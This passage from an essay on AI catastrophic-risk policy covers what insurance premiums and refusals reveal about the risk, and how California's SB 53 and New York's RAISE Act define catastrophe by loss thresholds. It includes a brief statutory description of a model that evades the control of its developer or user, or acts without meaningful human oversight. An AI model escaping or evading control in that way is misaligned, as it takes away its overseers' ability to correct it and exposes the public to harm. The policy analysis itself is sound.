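If insurers don't knowingly sell cover below expected loss, a premium puts an upper bound on the probability they assign to a loss that exhausts the layer. The premium is at least the expected payment, which is at least the layer's limit times that probability. For the layer from $10 billion to $50 billion, a premium of $816 million implies that the insurer puts the chance of a loss above $50 billion at no more than $816 million divided by $40 billion, or about 2%. In the example that chance is 0.02%, so the bound is valid but a hundred times too high, because most of the premium pays for capital.

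Premiums reveal more about expected losses in the lower layers, where expected claims make up more of the price. Several insurers' prices for the same AI system at different attachment points would help to estimate the loss curve up to perhaps a few billion dollars. Premiums could also show whether insurers charge less for systems with better safeguards, which is useful even if no insurer knows the total expected loss.

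A refusal to insure shows only that no price would satisfy both sides, which is consistent with many beliefs about the risk. The insurer may think a disaster is likely. It may also think a disaster is very unlikely but be unable to raise the capital, or fear that one flaw would cause too many claims. The customer may not want to pay, because bankruptcy already protects its owners from the largest losses. In the example, the yearly chance of a loss above $50 billion is 1 in 35,000 if α = 1.5 and 1 in 700 if α = 0.5, and an insurer with $10 billion of capital would have to decline the risk in both cases. No company would sell cover against human extinction, whatever its probability, because nobody would be left to claim.

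AI exclusions, and low premiums for policies that pay at most $10 million, are therefore poor guides to the risk of catastrophe. Governments can learn more by asking insurers directly how large a specified loss would be, as in the terrorism exercise that Carpenter wants to extend to AI, since insurers can answer without agreeing to pay.

### Where California and New York draw the line

Legislators have mostly defined catastrophe by a threshold rather than by expected harm. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of frontier models, those trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. It defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's work on such a model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss.

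The incident must also happen in one of three ways: the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; without meaningful human oversight, it carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it; or it evades the control of its developer or user. The largest developers have to publish how they assess and reduce these risks.

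New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. The legislature originally set the threshold at 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Amendments in 2026 replaced this with a definition modeled on California's, so both states now use more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage.

Lowering the threshold from 100 people to 50 changes which events count, but it has almost no effect on the amount of harm above the threshold. If the chance of more than 50 deaths is 1% a year, the layer from 50 to 100 deaths contributes at most half an expected death a year.

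Other parts of the definition matter more. The harm must come from a single incident, so the 3,000 deaths in 3,000 hospitals caused by the flawed medical model in the earlier example might count as one catastrophe, or as 3,000 separate incidents that each fall short of one. The definition also restricts how the harm comes about. The Binance theft was more than six times the dollar threshold, but it probably falls outside the definition because people directed it.

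### One point on the curve

A threshold marks one point on the exceedance curve, and systems that match at that point can differ greatly beyond it. The example began at $1 billion, which is also the threshold in both laws. Suppose three AI systems each have a 1% yearly chance of causing losses above $1 billion, but each has a different one of the three tail indices. Their expected losses above the threshold are $19.8 million, $92.1 million and $1.98 billion a year.

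The same is true of deaths. If each system has a 1% yearly chance of killing more than 50 people, and deaths are capped at 8 billion, expected deaths from such events are about 1.5, 10 and 12,600 a year for the three systems.

Comparing two systems by their chance of passing the threshold can rank them in the wrong order. If the system with α = 1.5 had a 2% chance of passing $1 billion instead of 1%, it would look twice as dangerous as the system with α = 0.5, although its expected loss above the threshold would be only a fiftieth as large. A developer who prevents many moderate failures could reduce the chance of a $1 billion accident without changing the chance of a $1 trillion accident.

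The laws specify a size of loss but not its probability, so they do not fix even one point on the loss distribution. "Foreseeable and material" could mean one chance in ten or one in 10,000. Two developers can report that they have assessed the same catastrophic risk and have very different probabilities in mind.

There is still a good case for thresholds. After an incident, investigators can count the dead and add up the damage, and a court can decide whether the threshold was exceeded. Nobody can observe an expected harm, and a rule that limited it would also give developers a reason to choose a tail that lowers the estimate. In the example, arguing for α = 1.5 instead of α = 0.5 cuts the estimate by 99%, and a company is unlikely to have any record that could prove the choice wrong. The probability of passing $1 billion, by contrast, is 1% for all three tails.

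A fairly low legal threshold makes forecasts easier to check, as do the lower thresholds suggested for expert surveys. If regulators collected each year developers' probabilities for the event defined in the statute, they could eventually compare those probabilities with what happened.

A second threshold would recover some of the information that a single one misses. The three systems in the example have yearly probabilities of 0.003%, 0.02% and 0.14% of causing a loss above $50 billion, so a regulator who asked for the probabilities at both thresholds could tell the systems apart. The probability at the higher threshold would be much harder to check. Even the most dangerous of the three would cause a loss that large only about once in 700 years, and until it did, its developer could report 0.003% with no incident to show that the figure was too low.
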